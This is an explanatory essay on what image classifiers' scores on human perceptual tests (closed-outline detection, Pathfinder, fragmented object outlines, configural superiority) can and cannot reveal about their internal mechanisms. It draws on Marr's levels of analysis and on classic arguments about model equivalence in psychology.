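# Whether human-style perceptual test performance by image classifiers reveals the mechanisms behind it

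## What are human-style perceptual tests, and what would count as a mechanism?

An image classifier is a trained artificial neural network that assigns an image to one of a set of categories, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Perceptual tests come from the psychology of vision. Each is a task or set of stimuli designed to isolate one aspect of how people see, such as whether they join scattered dots into a line, or whether they recognize an object by its shape or its surface. Since the late 2010s, researchers have given many of these tests to image classifiers. They often use the results to draw conclusions about the inside of the network, inferring that it works as people do if it scores as they do, or that it lacks something people have if it fails where they succeed. Judging these conclusions requires knowing what the tests measure, how researchers can give them to a network, and what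 counts as a mechanism.

### Measuring an impression

The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century held that a perceived whole differs from the sum of its parts. Much of their work concerned perceptual grouping, which is seeing separate elements as one thing. Their evidence was mostly demonstrations, such as a pattern of dots in which the reader agrees that certain dots belong together. Such demonstrations produce no measurements and cannot settle a disagreement between two observers. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, the vision scientist David Marr (1976) thought that the school had many insights but had dissolved "into the fog of subjectivism".

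In 1977 the psychologist James Pomerantz and two colleagues published a quantitative test that uses an odd-one-out task. A display has four quadrants with a small figure in each. Three of the figures are identical, and the participant has to locate the fourth as quickly as possible. In the simplest version, each figure is a diagonal line, and the odd one leans the other way. The experimenter then adds the same L-shaped corner to all four quadrants. The corner itself carries no information about which quadrant is odd, but it forms a triangle with one diagonal and an arrow with the other.

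People respond faster when the added lines complete the triangle and the arrow. In *Perceptual Organization in Vision*, a thesis that Pomerantz supervised, Stupina (2010) gives a reaction time of 1884 for the bare diagonals and 749 for the completed shapes (her figure states no unit, but milliseconds are the natural reading). Psychologists call this gain a configural superiority effect. It is unexpected, Stupina explains, because extra lines increase the processing load, may mask or crowd the target, and give the participant more chances to attend to the wrong element. Most additions do slow people down.

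The gain is evidence of grouping. If the visual system processed every line separately, the quadrants would still differ only in the tilt of one diagonal, and the corners would at best have no effect. If people get faster, they must be using a property that exists only in the combination. Kimchi and Bloch (1998) say such properties do not belong to the components themselves and depend on the relations among them. Pomerantz calls them emergent features. Closure is one, because the triangle is a closed figure and the arrow is not.

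In *Neural Signatures of the Configural Superiority Effect and Fundamental Emergent Features*, Costa, Orsten-Hooge and colleagues (2018) tested whether extra lines alone make a figure easier to see. They showed 16 adults three kinds of display for 200 milliseconds each: bare diagonals, triangles and arrows, and figures with as many lines as the triangles and arrows but no strong emergent features. People were faster and more accurate with the triangles and arrows than with either of the other displays, so the number of lines does not explain the gain. Costa and colleagues cite work that found the configural superiority effect in chimpanzees, though other researchers did not find it in rats.

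Pomerantz and Mary Portillo later reduced the task to dots. Each quadrant starts with one dot, and the odd quadrant has its dot in a different place. Adding a second dot in the same position in every quadrant creates pairs that differ in spacing or slant, and adding a third can put the dots in a straight line. Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, report that people in these experiments responded faster by 0.38 seconds for proximity, 0.36 for linearity and 0.22 for orientation. Measuring grouping by response time allows different kinds of grouping to be compared.

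The time difference does not show what produces it. An arrow and a triangle differ in closure, but Stupina points out that they also differ in the number of free line ends (three against none), in how the lines meet, and in whether the figure seems to point somewhere. Reaction times and accuracies had not settled whether the brain has one general grouping process or several separate ones, so Costa and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp.

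### From pixels to a category

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The numbers pass through a series of layers made up of units. A typical unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer has one unit per category, and the classifier's answer is the category whose unit has the highest output.

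The weights come from training. A program feeds the network a labelled image, computes how far the scores are from the correct label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many times. Studies in this literature often use ImageNet, a training set of over a million photographs in a thousand categories. Nobody programs in rules for recognising cats or grouping dots, so researchers have to discover afterwards what procedure the finished network follows.

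Designs differ in how information from one part of the image reaches another. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position. If a filter covers 3 × 3 pixels and has weights *w*, its output at position (*x*, *y*) is

output(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w*(*i*, *j*) · input(*x* + *i*, *y* + *j*), with *i* and *j* each running from −1 to 1.

A unit in the first layer depends on a 3 × 3 square of the image. A unit in the second layer combines nine neighbouring first-layer outputs, so it depends on a 5 × 5 square. A unit in the third layer depends on a 7 × 7 square, and so on. The part of the image that can influence a unit is its receptive field. Most convolutional networks also shrink the grid between layers, which makes receptive fields grow faster, but it still takes several layers before two distant points can affect the same unit.

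A vision transformer cuts the image into patches instead. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 × 16, gives 196 of them. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Components called attention heads then let every patch draw information from every other. For each patch *i*, a head computes a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ, each a list of numbers obtained with learned weights. The share that patch *i* takes from patch *j* is

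*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the queries and keys and the sum runs over all patches. The head's output for patch *i* is the sum of all the values *v*ⱼ, each multiplied by its share. Opposite corners of the image can thus exchange information in the very first layer.

This matters for grouping because people often group elements that lie far apart. But the design only limits which information a network can combine, and where. A trained transformer may give nearly all the weight to neighbouring patches, and a convolutional network with a very large receptive field may still base most of its answers on small details.

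### Putting a test to a network

A classifier only outputs scores for the categories it was trained on, so it cannot follow the instruction "point to the odd one". It also has no reaction time in the psychologist's sense, because a standard network runs through the same layers for every image. Researchers have dealt with these limits in three ways.

Experimenters can retrain the network on the task. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) took a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further to separate images with a closed outline from images without one. This gives an accuracy that is easy to compare with a human score. But the extra training changes the network, and what it learns depends on the images the experimenters happened to draw.

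Researchers can test a network without retraining it by reading its existing category answers. In the best-known case, the shape in each image indicates one category and the texture another, so the answer shows which of the two prevailed. This method only suits questions that can be posed in terms of the network's own categories, which rules out asking whether a set of dots belongs together.

The remaining option is to compare internal activity, which is how Biscione and Bowers adapted Pomerantz's task. They presented two images separately, recorded the activity of all the units in a layer as a list of numbers, and calculated the distance between the two lists. They did this for a base pair, then for the same pair with an uninformative addition. If the addition moves the lists further apart, the layer separates the composite images better than the base images, and Biscione and Bowers count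 this as the network's version of configural superiority. The method needs no training or categories, but it requires decisions that the human experiment doesn't, such as which layer to read and how to define distance. When Biscione and Bowers replaced Euclidean distance with a measure that ignores the overall strength of the activity, the results shifted slightly.

### Levels of description

A mechanism is the set of internal steps and parts that produce a response. These can be described in more or less detail, so two people who disagree about whether a network has "the human mechanism" may have different descriptions in mind. Researchers usually address this problem with a scheme from Marr, who argued that anything that processes information needs to be described at several levels, and that these levels are only loosely related.

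Marr's 1976 paper lists four levels and his book of 1982 has three, which Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, set out:

- The computational level specifies what the system computes, and why that is the right thing to compute in its surroundings.
- The algorithmic level specifies how the system encodes its inputs and outputs, and by which procedure it gets from one to the other.
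- The implementation level specifies the parts that carry out the procedure, such as neurons or transistors, and what each part does.

Marr illustrated the separation with the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. A digital computer can calculate it serially with the fast Fourier transform algorithm, and a laser and photographic plates can do it in parallel. Both methods perform the same computation using different algorithms and hardware.

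The top level is easy to confuse with behaviour. Tomaso Poggio, who discussed the levels at length with Marr in the spring of 1976, recalls that they started from a paper he had written with Werner Reichardt on the fly's visual system. That paper had the organism's behaviour at the top level, and Marr insisted on replacing it with computation. A perceptual test records behaviour, in the form of responses to a finite number of images. A claim about what the system computes goes beyond that record, because it states a rule that also covers images the system has never been shown.

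Two different procedures can decide whether an outline is closed when each picture contains one thin line that neither branches nor crosses itself. The first starts at some point on the line, follows it, and answers "closed" if it arrives back at the start. The second checks the picture one small window at a time for a free end, a place where the line stops. It answers "open" if it finds one and "closed" if it has checked every window without finding one. Because a line of this kind has either two free ends or none, the two procedures agree on every such picture, so they compute the same thing over this set of pictures.

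At the algorithmic level, tracing the line and searching for free ends have little in common. Tracing relates each piece of the line to the next, all the way round the figure, while searching for free ends doesn't relate the pieces to each other. Psychologists believe that people do something closer to tracing, called contour integration, in which they link separate edge pieces across the image into one line. This distinction makes the closed-outline experiment by Funke and colleagues interesting, because a network might use either procedure or some third one.

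The agreement also depends on the pictures. If a picture has a loose stroke beside a closed outline, following the outline still gives "closed", but searching for free ends gives "open". So a claim that two systems compute the same thing must specify the images it covers.

The same algorithm can also be implemented in different ways. A filter in a convolutional network could detect free ends, and so could some combination of attention heads. Neurons apparently could too, since Marr's paper mentions cells in the visual cortex that seem to respond best where an edge or a bar ends. A person and a network that both searched for free ends would share an algorithm but implement it with entirely different parts.

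Behavioural tests bear mainly on the algorithmic level, which is where Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) place them when they apply Marr's scheme to AI systems in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. Cognitive psychologists have long inferred mental procedures from reaction times, error patterns and similarity judgements, and Ku and colleagues propose using similar methods on networks. For perceptual tests, the relevant algorithm is the one the trained network applies to an image. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes earlier work in which "algorithm" instead means the learning algorithm that trains the network, and the network's design belongs to the implementation. In that sense, two networks could share an algorithm and still have learned quite different ways of telling closed outlines from open ones.

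### The inference

With these terms in place, the argument from a good test result to a mechanism has the following form:

1. People pass perceptual test T by means of mechanism M.
2. The network passes T.
3. Therefore, the network uses M.

What the conclusion claims depends on the level at which M is described. If M is only a computation, the conclusion adds little to the second premise, since a network that passes T already gives the right answers on T's images. If M is a set of physical parts, hardly anyone means the conclusion literally, because a classifier has no neurons. They usually mean that it has a corresponding feature, such as connections that feed later results back to earlier stages. The conclusion is most interesting at the level in between, where M is a procedure such as contour integration. Funke and colleagues call it "enticing" to infer from a network's high accuracy on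 closed outlines that the network has learned the concept of closure and perhaps integrates contours much as people do.

The first premise is a claim about people and needs its own evidence. The second needs a criterion for passing, which might be a certain accuracy or a human-like pattern of gains and losses across conditions.

The argument from a poor result is the mirror image:

1. People pass perceptual test T by means of mechanism M.
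2. The network fails T.
3. Therefore, the network lacks M.

Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre reasoned similarly in a 2018 study that Funke and colleagues discuss. Convolutional networks had trouble judging whether two shapes were the same, but a version of the model with attention did not show the same deficit. Kim, Ricci and Serre concluded that feedback mechanisms of the kind found in human vision, such as attention, working memory or perceptual grouping, are probably important for abstract visual reasoning.

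## When a network tells closed outlines from open ones, has it joined up the line?

Funke and colleagues expected their network to do badly at telling closed outlines from open ones, because contour integration needs information from distant parts of the image and earlier studies had suggested that convolutional networks rely mainly on small details. In *Challenges of Comparing Human and Machine Perception*, a 2020 article for The Gradient, Judy Borowski and Christina Funke recall their surprise when the network got almost every image right. They and their colleagues then tried to find out how it did this, and partly succeeded.

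### The outlines and the scores

Each 256 × 256 pixel image contains one main outline with three to nine straight segments. To draw a closed outline, a program picks points at random distances and directions from a centre and connects them in order. For an open outline, it puts two points in one of the directions, 20 to 50 pixels apart, and leaves out the line between them. It then scatters 10 to 25 distractors around the outline, each a single line or two joined lines, with segments 32 to 64 pixels long. Every closed image has an open partner with the same distractors, so the two classes differ in little except the gap.

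Nineteen people saw two images one after the other, for 100 milliseconds each, and reported which one contained a closed outline. They were right 88.39% of the time. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, was trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on 14,000 outline images. It scored 99.95% on new images of the same kind.

These figures show only that people and the network can both judge closure well. They do not show that the network is better at it, because the people compared two images they had seen very briefly, while the network judged one image at a time with no time limit.

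### Fifteen variations

If the network had learned to follow a line and check that it closes, it should also correctly classify lines that look different from those in training. Funke and colleagues therefore ran 15 generalisation tests, using images that differed systematically from the training images, without further training. They adjusted the cut-off between "closed" and "open" for each test, so that the network could not fail merely because all its outputs had shifted up or down.

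| Accuracy of ResNet-50 | Changes to the images |
|---|---|
| High (7 tests) | Curved outlines 50 or 100 pixels across; more segments in the outline; no distractors; distractors with one long and one short segment; an extra dashed closed outline; extra curved open lines |
| Reduced (2 tests) | Curved outlines 150 pixels across; lines without the grey pixels that smooth their edges |
| At or near chance (6 tests) | Three changes of line width; two changes of line colour; dashed curved outlines |

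The network's failures on width and colour seem to count against the idea that it joins up the line, because a person can follow a line whether it is black or white. Funke and colleagues confirmed this for white lines, on which people scored 90.52% and the network did little better than chance. They did not test people on the other 14 variants but expected them to do well, which is plausible.

Still, a network has to detect a line before it can follow it, and this one was trained on dark lines 2.5 pixels thick. A change of width or colour might stop it detecting the line, even if its linking procedure works. The failures also depended on the training images, since accuracy on some of the variants changed when Funke and colleagues retrained the network on outlines drawn over photographs of varying contrast.

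The group became more cautious about these results. In the conference version, *The Notorious Difficulty of Comparing Human and Machine Perception*, Borowski, Funke and colleagues (2019) stated flatly that the model "did not learn this concept". They had also found that they could reverse the network's answer by changing pixel brightness too slightly for people to notice. This is good evidence that the network responds to something people ignore, but it doesn't show what else the network responds to. By 2021 the group thought it was as hard to prove that the network lacks the concept of closure as to prove that it has the concept.

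### A network limited to small patches

Funke and colleagues next tested whether the task requires joining up the line at all, using BagNet-33, a network that cannot do so. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built it from ResNet-50 by replacing most of the 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which do not enlarge the receptive field. Even in the last convolutional layer, each unit depends on at most a 33 × 33 pixel square of the image.

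For each such patch *p*, BagNet computes a list of features *f*(*p*), and a fixed set of weights *w* turns the list into one number, the patch's evidence for a category. The score for the category is the average over all *N* patches:

score = (1/*N*) Σₚ *w* · *f*(*p*).

No later step compares one patch with another. A patch contributes the same amount wherever it lies and whatever surrounds it, so five loose wheels would be stronger evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of one. Even so, BagNet-33's top five answers include the right category for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. Its answers are easy to explain because one can map how much each patch contributed. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch a tench like to be photographed holding it.

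BagNet-33 can't follow an outline that extends beyond one patch. After fine-tuning on the closed-outline images, it still scored close to 90%.

The map of evidence showed how BagNet told closed outlines from open ones. The distractors put between 20 and 50 loose ends in nearly every image, closed or open, so simply searching for free ends would not have worked. But no segment of a distractor was shorter than 32 pixels, while segments of the main outline could be. A line end on a shorter segment therefore meant that the outline was open, and BagNet used this as evidence. Borowski and colleagues had described the cue in 2019 as several edges close to an end point. That description fits, because when the last segment is short, the next corner falls within the same patch as the line end. An open outline whose last segments are both long would lack the cue, which may be why BagNet did not do better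 than 90%.

Funke and colleagues had built the images in matched pairs to remove such cues, which researchers often call shortcuts, but they overlooked this one until BagNet's results revealed it.

### Did ResNet-50 use the same cue?

ResNet-50 cannot have depended heavily on the short line ends that BagNet used, even though BagNet's design is based on ResNet-50 and the cue was there in ResNet-50's training images. In one of the 15 tests, each two-segment distractor has one long and one short segment, so short segments with a free end appear in both closed and open images and no longer distinguish them. BagNet failed on these images, as expected, but ResNet-50 did well.

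The study shows that a network can reach nearly 90% on these images without joining up the line, so a high score is not evidence of contour integration. How ResNet-50 reached its higher score of 99.95% remains unknown. It may have linked the segments in a way that fails when the lines look unfamiliar, or it may have used other cues that need a larger window than BagNet's.

Brendel and Bethge's tests give some reason to expect a difference between the two networks. They masked separate parts of a photograph one at a time, then all together. In BagNet, the combined effect equals the sum of the single effects if the parts are far enough apart. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, came close to this for parts more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks deviated more. BagNet is therefore useful for finding local cues in a set of images, but less useful for learning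 what a deep network does with them.

The larger cue may be the gap itself, though this is a conjecture based on how the program draws the images. In training, the two ends of an open outline were always 20 to 50 pixels apart, so a detector with a window of that size could respond to two nearby line ends with nothing between them. Distractors with unequal segments would not affect it. The program opened the curved outlines by removing a sixth of a slightly wavy circle, which leaves a gap about as wide as the radius. The gap was therefore about 25 or 50 pixels at the two smaller sizes, where ResNet-50 did well, and about 75 pixels at the largest, where its accuracy fell. Large outlines are unusual in other ways too, so the drop could have another cause. Varying the gap while keeping the outline the same size would test the conjecture.

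### Removing the local cues

Another approach is to design the images so that no small patch is informative. Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, using a task called Pathfinder, which they adapted from experiments on people. Each image shows two long dashed paths among many shorter ones, and two white circles. In half of the images the circles mark the two ends of one path, and in the other half they mark the ends of different paths. The network has to decide whether a path connects the circles.

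Every image contains both long paths, whether or not one of them connects the circles, so loose ends and lone circles are equally common in the two classes. The program also starts the two paths near each other, because otherwise the circles would tend to be further apart when no path connects them, and a network could answer from distance alone. Linsley and colleagues made three sets of a million images each, with long paths of 6, 9 and 14 dashes.

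Small convolutional networks had great difficulty with the task. Those with a single feature-extraction layer did no better than chance on paths of 9 or 14 dashes. Among the five-layer networks, only the one with the largest filters came close to solving the longest paths. A 152-layer ResNet solved the task, but the 18-layer and 50-layer versions did not. Several convolutional networks designed to label every pixel of an image also did well.

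Linsley and colleagues' own network needed only one layer for this. Its units exchange signals with their neighbours over several rounds, as cells in the visual cortex do through horizontal connections. It was almost as accurate on the longest paths as on the shortest, and ResNet-152 needed nearly a thousand times as many adjustable weights to match it. Their network required at least four rounds for paths of 6 dashes, six for paths of 9 and eight for paths of 14. People also take longer when the two ends are further apart along the curve. Linsley and colleagues took this as a sign that activity spreads along the target path from one end to the other.

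If a network needs more rounds of processing for longer paths, that result is more informative than an accuracy score because it concerns how the processing unfolds. But it does not show that the network traces the line. Each round also enlarges the area from which a unit receives signals, so almost any procedure that relates distant points would need more rounds for longer paths.

Both studies used ResNet-50, but Funke and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, while Linsley and colleagues started from random weights. The network's failure to learn to join up the dashes in Pathfinder therefore doesn't show that it never joined up the closed outlines in Funke and colleagues' study.

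Later work with transformers showed how much the starting weights matter on this task. *Long Range Arena* (2020), a set of tests for networks that process long sequences, includes a version of Pathfinder with images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. As *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) describes, the network receives each image row by row as a list of 1,024 pixels. A transformer trained from random weights got 71.40% right, where guessing gives 50%. On Path-X, a version with 128 × 128 pixels, none of the networks in that comparison learned anything.

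Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, repeated the experiment with transformers of the same size, but first trained them without labels to fill in the hidden half of the pixels in the task's own training images. After this pretraining, the network reached 88.45% on Pathfinder and 87.73% on Path-X. A larger transformer with a different way of encoding position scored 94.16% and 92.98% after the same pretraining. The larger transformer reached 84.72% on Path-X even without pretraining, so part of the earlier failure came from the size and set-up of the networks.

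A network can fill in a hidden dash more easily if it uses the position and slant of the dashes around it, so the extra stage could plausibly teach it how dashes line up before it has to judge any path. This is a guess about the mechanism, and the accuracies do not test it. A network could decide whether two circles share a path by spreading outwards from one circle, or by grouping all the dashes into paths and then checking whether both circles are on the same one.

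A high score on Pathfinder is better evidence of long-range linking than a high score on closed outlines, because Pathfinder's designers removed the obvious local cues. But they could only remove the cues they had thought of, so running BagNet on the Pathfinder images, as Funke and colleagues did on theirs, would be a useful check.

### Broken outlines of real objects

Closed outlines and dashed paths are artificial, and the networks in these experiments had been trained specifically on them. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) looked for contour integration in the recognition of everyday objects. They replaced the outlines of objects such as a pan, a boot or a lamp with separate fragments, at nine densities from 12% to 100% of the maximum number of fragments. The fragments were either short line segments pointing along the outline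 or round dots with no direction, which the researchers call phosphenes.

Fifty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.33% of the time. Half the people saw segments and half saw dots. Lonnqvist and colleagues ran the same images through 1,038 networks. Where a network's ImageNet categories allowed it, they took its answer directly. For each network, they also trained a simple classifier on the activity of the second-to-last layer, using ten fragmented images per category at each density.

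People still got half of the images right when only 35% of the fragments were there. Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted curves to the results of the people and of 528 networks that others had trained, with *x* as the percentage of fragments:

- people: accuracy = 0.29 log *x* − 0.51
- networks, existing categories: accuracy = 0.04 log *x* − 0.03
- networks, newly trained classifier: accuracy = 0.09 log *x* + 0.03

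With natural logarithms, which reproduce the 50% that people scored at *x* = 35, the curves give about 83%, 15% and 44% for the full set of fragments. These are averages, and accuracy varied widely between networks. It rose steeply with the number of images in the training set (a correlation of 0.81 across all 1,038 networks), and networks trained on around five billion images came closest to people. The type of network mattered much less. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts text and images, received the same instructions as the people and did nearly as well.

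Lonnqvist and colleagues tested whether a network joins up the fragments by subtracting its accuracy on dots from its accuracy on segments, a difference they call integration bias. They reasoned that both versions trace the same outlines, but people link fragments far more readily when the fragments line up. People were much more accurate with segments than with dots, and networks showed a smaller advantage. Networks with a larger integration bias were more accurate overall, and the bias tended to grow with the size of the training set (a correlation of 0.59). They conclude that contour integration is a mechanism networks can learn from enough data, without built-in horizontal connections.

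The correlation with training data is solid, but the inference from it to contour integration is weaker. A segment, unlike a dot, shows which way the outline runs at that point, even when nothing links it to its neighbours. A network could collect these directions one by one, much as BagNet collects evidence from patches, and gain from segments without joining any two of them. The results for people raise a similar doubt. Their advantage with segments was nearly the same at every density. If linking produced the whole advantage, one might expect it to grow as the fragments got closer together, because people generally find a line of separate dashes harder to detect as the dashes move apart.

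Besides reporting correlations, Lonnqvist and colleagues ran an experiment in which they trained small ResNets on fragmented images. These networks acquired an integration bias. When shape and texture pointed to different categories, they also favoured shape more than a network that other researchers had trained specifically to favour it. Lonnqvist and colleagues infer that contour integration leads to a preference for shape. But networks trained on dots, without any segments, also showed this stronger preference, so aligned fragments were not necessary for it.

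The study's 13 network families do not include BagNet, the obvious control. If a BagNet limited to 33-pixel patches also did better with segments than with dots at low densities, where neighbouring fragments rarely fall within one patch, then integration bias would be measuring sensitivity to local direction. If it showed no such gain, there would be a much stronger case that the larger networks join the fragments.

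## Why can different mechanisms produce the same test scores?

BagNet's success with closed outlines showed that a network can do well on a perceptual test without the procedure people are thought to use. Psychologists had difficulty inferring mechanisms from test scores decades before anyone tested an image classifier, and their work helps explain why this difficulty arises and when an experiment can overcome it.

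### The form of the argument

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examined how researchers reason from artificial networks to minds and brains. They found that much of this reasoning relies on an unstated rule: if a model's results correlate with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what people do. Writing P for the correlation and Q for the claim that the model does what people do, the argument is:

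1. If P, then Q.
2. P.
3. Therefore, Q.

The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone explicitly believes its first premise. The defensible premise is the converse, that if a model does what people do, it will produce results like theirs ("if Q, then P"). Inferring Q from P on that premise is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

Very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs, a principle that philosophers call multiple realizability. Guest and Martin illustrate this with two mantelpiece clocks that look alike and both tell the time, one by clockwork and the other with a microchip. The clockwork clock needs winding, but we can't conclude that the digital one does just because it also tells the time. Likewise, we can't conclude that an image classifier uses contour integration, as people do, just because it passes the same perceptual test.

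Researchers also apply the rule selectively. A change to a photograph of a panda that is too small for people to notice can make a network label it a gibbon. The network does not do what people do, so by the rule its results should not correlate with theirs on ordinary photographs either. Nobody concludes this, and researchers usually say instead that the network needs different training or an additional component. Guest and Martin ask why anyone should rely on the rule when a model succeeds if the rule doesn't hold when a model fails.

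The inference can still be useful despite its logical form. A doctor who infers measles from a rash also reasons from an effect to a cause, and the diagnosis is reasonable if few other illnesses produce that rash. Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation, and Guest and Martin acknowledge that it has the same form as affirming the consequent. They worry that the field may not yet have the selection of good explanations that abduction requires.

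### Sufficient and necessary mechanisms

A mechanism is sufficient for a task if a system can do the task using it, and necessary if no system can do the task without it. If contour integration were necessary for recognising closed outlines, any network that recognised them would have to integrate contours. But experiments on people can show only which mechanisms people use or need. Building a network that has the mechanism and passes the test shows only that the mechanism is sufficient. For instance, Kim, Ricci and Serre's network with attention handled same-different problems, but this did not show that the problems require attention.

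Funke and colleagues add that if a network performs well using some mechanism, it does not follow that people use that mechanism too.

Funke and colleagues illustrate this with the rotating snakes illusion, a still picture of patterned rings that seem to turn. In 2018 Eiji Watanabe and colleagues reported that a network trained to predict video frames reproduced the illusion. People need small eye movements or blinks to see the rings turn, and the network has no equivalent of either. Funke's team therefore argues that the network's mechanism must differ from the human one.

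This is convincing for the process as a whole, but part of it could still be similar in people and the network. In people, an eye movement shifts the image on the retina, and later stages of the visual system turn that shift into an impression of rotation. The network has no such shift, but its later processing might still resemble those stages, and reproducing the illusion does not settle whether it does.

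### Rivals that no finite test excludes

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states, which an experimenter can examine only by feeding in inputs and recording outputs. He proved that, for any finite experiment on such a machine, other machines would have given the same results, although some further experiment would distinguish them from the original. One example is a copy of the machine with a counter added. If the experiment used 500 inputs, the copy behaves like the original for the first 500 and differently after that.

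A standard classifier treats each image separately, so a rival rule would give the same answers on every test image but a different answer on some other image. A finite test therefore cannot establish what the network computes, let alone how. Most of these rivals are as contrived as the counter, but some are not. For example, tracing a line and searching for free ends give the same answers unless a picture contains a stray stroke.

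### Rivals that agree on every input

More testing can expose Moore's rivals. *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) described a harder case, in which two systems respond identically to everything. Psychologists were then arguing about whether people store visual images as something like pictures or as propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false. The psychologist John Anderson had defended the propositional view, but he now argued that behavioural data could not decide the question.

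His proof divides a mental process into three operations. Encoding, *E*, turns a stimulus *S* into an internal representation. A transformation, *T*, changes the representation, and decoding, *D*, turns the result into a response. Suppose there is a second format and a function *f* that translates each representation into its own counterpart in that format, so that *f*⁻¹ can translate it back. A system using the second format can then work as follows:

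*E*′(*S*) = *f*(*E*(*S*))

*T*′(*x*) = *f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(*x*)))

*D*′(*x*) = *D*(*f*⁻¹(*x*))

The new transformation translates the representation into the old format, does what the first system did, and translates the result back. The translations cancel out, so both systems give the same response to every stimulus. They also go through corresponding steps, so their reaction times match if each step takes as long as its counterpart. That might require the second system to compute faster, but Anderson thought too little was known about the brain to rule this out.

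Anderson applied the proof to an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In his picture model, the letter is a grid of filled and empty squares, which the model rotates in small steps until the letter is upright and then compares with a stored grid. In his propositional model, an R is a list of statements about six line segments, their lengths, the angles between them, and their direction relative to the letter's axis. This model changes the number for the letter's orientation in equally small steps. In both models, a letter that starts further from upright takes more steps, so both predict the same increase in response time. The propositional model changes the angle directly, without converting its list into a grid and back, so a rival model may be simple even if the formula that guarantees its existence looks cumbersome.

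The same method works on a classifier. Suppose one layer passes a list of activities *h* to the next layer, which multiplies it by weights *W*. For any invertible matrix *A*, we can insert a step that turns *h* into *Ah* and replace *W* with *WA*⁻¹. Because *WA*⁻¹*Ah* = *Wh*, the classifier still gives the same answer for every image, even though the numbers passed between the two layers have changed.

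Few people would say that the altered classifier recognises objects by a different mechanism. Anderson sympathised with the view that the distinction between two such systems is almost meaningless. But a stricter standard would require two systems to follow the same procedure as well as produce the same outputs. The two letter models differ by that standard, since one turns a picture and the other adjusts a number. Anderson agreed with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn that a theory has to specify both a representation and the processes that operate on it, but he denied that behaviour alone could identify the right pair.

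Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support this conclusion. One of the five fallacies he saw in Anderson's argument was the assumption that an invertible function relates the states of the rival theories. The objection matters for networks because many of them discard information. BagNet, for instance, gives the same score to any two images that contain the same patches in different arrangements, so no function can recover the arrangement from the score. A network that uses the arrangement can therefore behave differently from BagNet, and a suitable test can show the difference.

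Anderson did not conclude that testing was pointless. Many models make different predictions, and an experiment that refutes one model also refutes all its equivalents.

### One item at a time or all at once

Psychologists have made more progress with the related question of whether people process several items serially (one after another) or in parallel (at the same time). Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, traces much of the modern debate to an experiment Saul Sternberg published in 1966. People searched their short-term memory for an item, and their reaction times rose in a nearly straight line with the number of items in memory. Many researchers took such a line to mean that the search was serial, because they assumed that a parallel search would take the same time for any number of items.

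That assumption was wrong. If the time per item varies and a person has to wait for the slowest item, parallel search also takes longer on average when there are more items. If capacity is unlimited, so that the average time for one item does not depend on how many others there are, the curve flattens as items are added. Sternberg could therefore rule out unlimited-capacity parallel search, but not parallel search in which the items share a limited capacity.

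For example, suppose a person needs 40 milliseconds to check one item with full capacity. Checking four items one after another takes 160 milliseconds, and so does checking all four at once with a quarter of the capacity for each. This hypothetical example is unrealistic because every check takes the same time, but other researchers built parallel models with variable times that also mimic serial search. Townsend and others later proved that wide classes of serial and parallel models are equivalent. Townsend also showed that either kind can account for typical accuracy results in experiments where people report everything they saw in a brief display.

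Townsend nevertheless insisted that researchers could and should use better experiments to distinguish the two. One method is to find two factors that each slow a different part of the task. Suppose, again with invented figures and no variation between trials, that each part normally takes 100 milliseconds and its factor adds 50.

| Response time in milliseconds | Neither part slowed | One part slowed | Both parts slowed |
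|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 200 | 250 | 300 |
| Parallel, response after both parts finish | 100 | 150 | 150 |

The delays add up in the serial system, but in the parallel system, slowing the second part adds no further delay because the person is already waiting for the first. The difference is smaller with realistic variation, but Townsend reports a proof that when the response has to wait for all of them, independent parallel processes produce a combined delay smaller than the sum of the separate delays.

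Another way to distinguish parallel from serial processing is to add a second target to a search display. White and Palmer explain that a standard parallel model predicts faster correct responses, because either target can trigger the response, while a standard serial model predicts no gain. Both predictions assume that the features of one stimulus don't affect how the observer processes the other, and that people respond as soon as they detect a target. More complicated versions of the two models can still make the same predictions.

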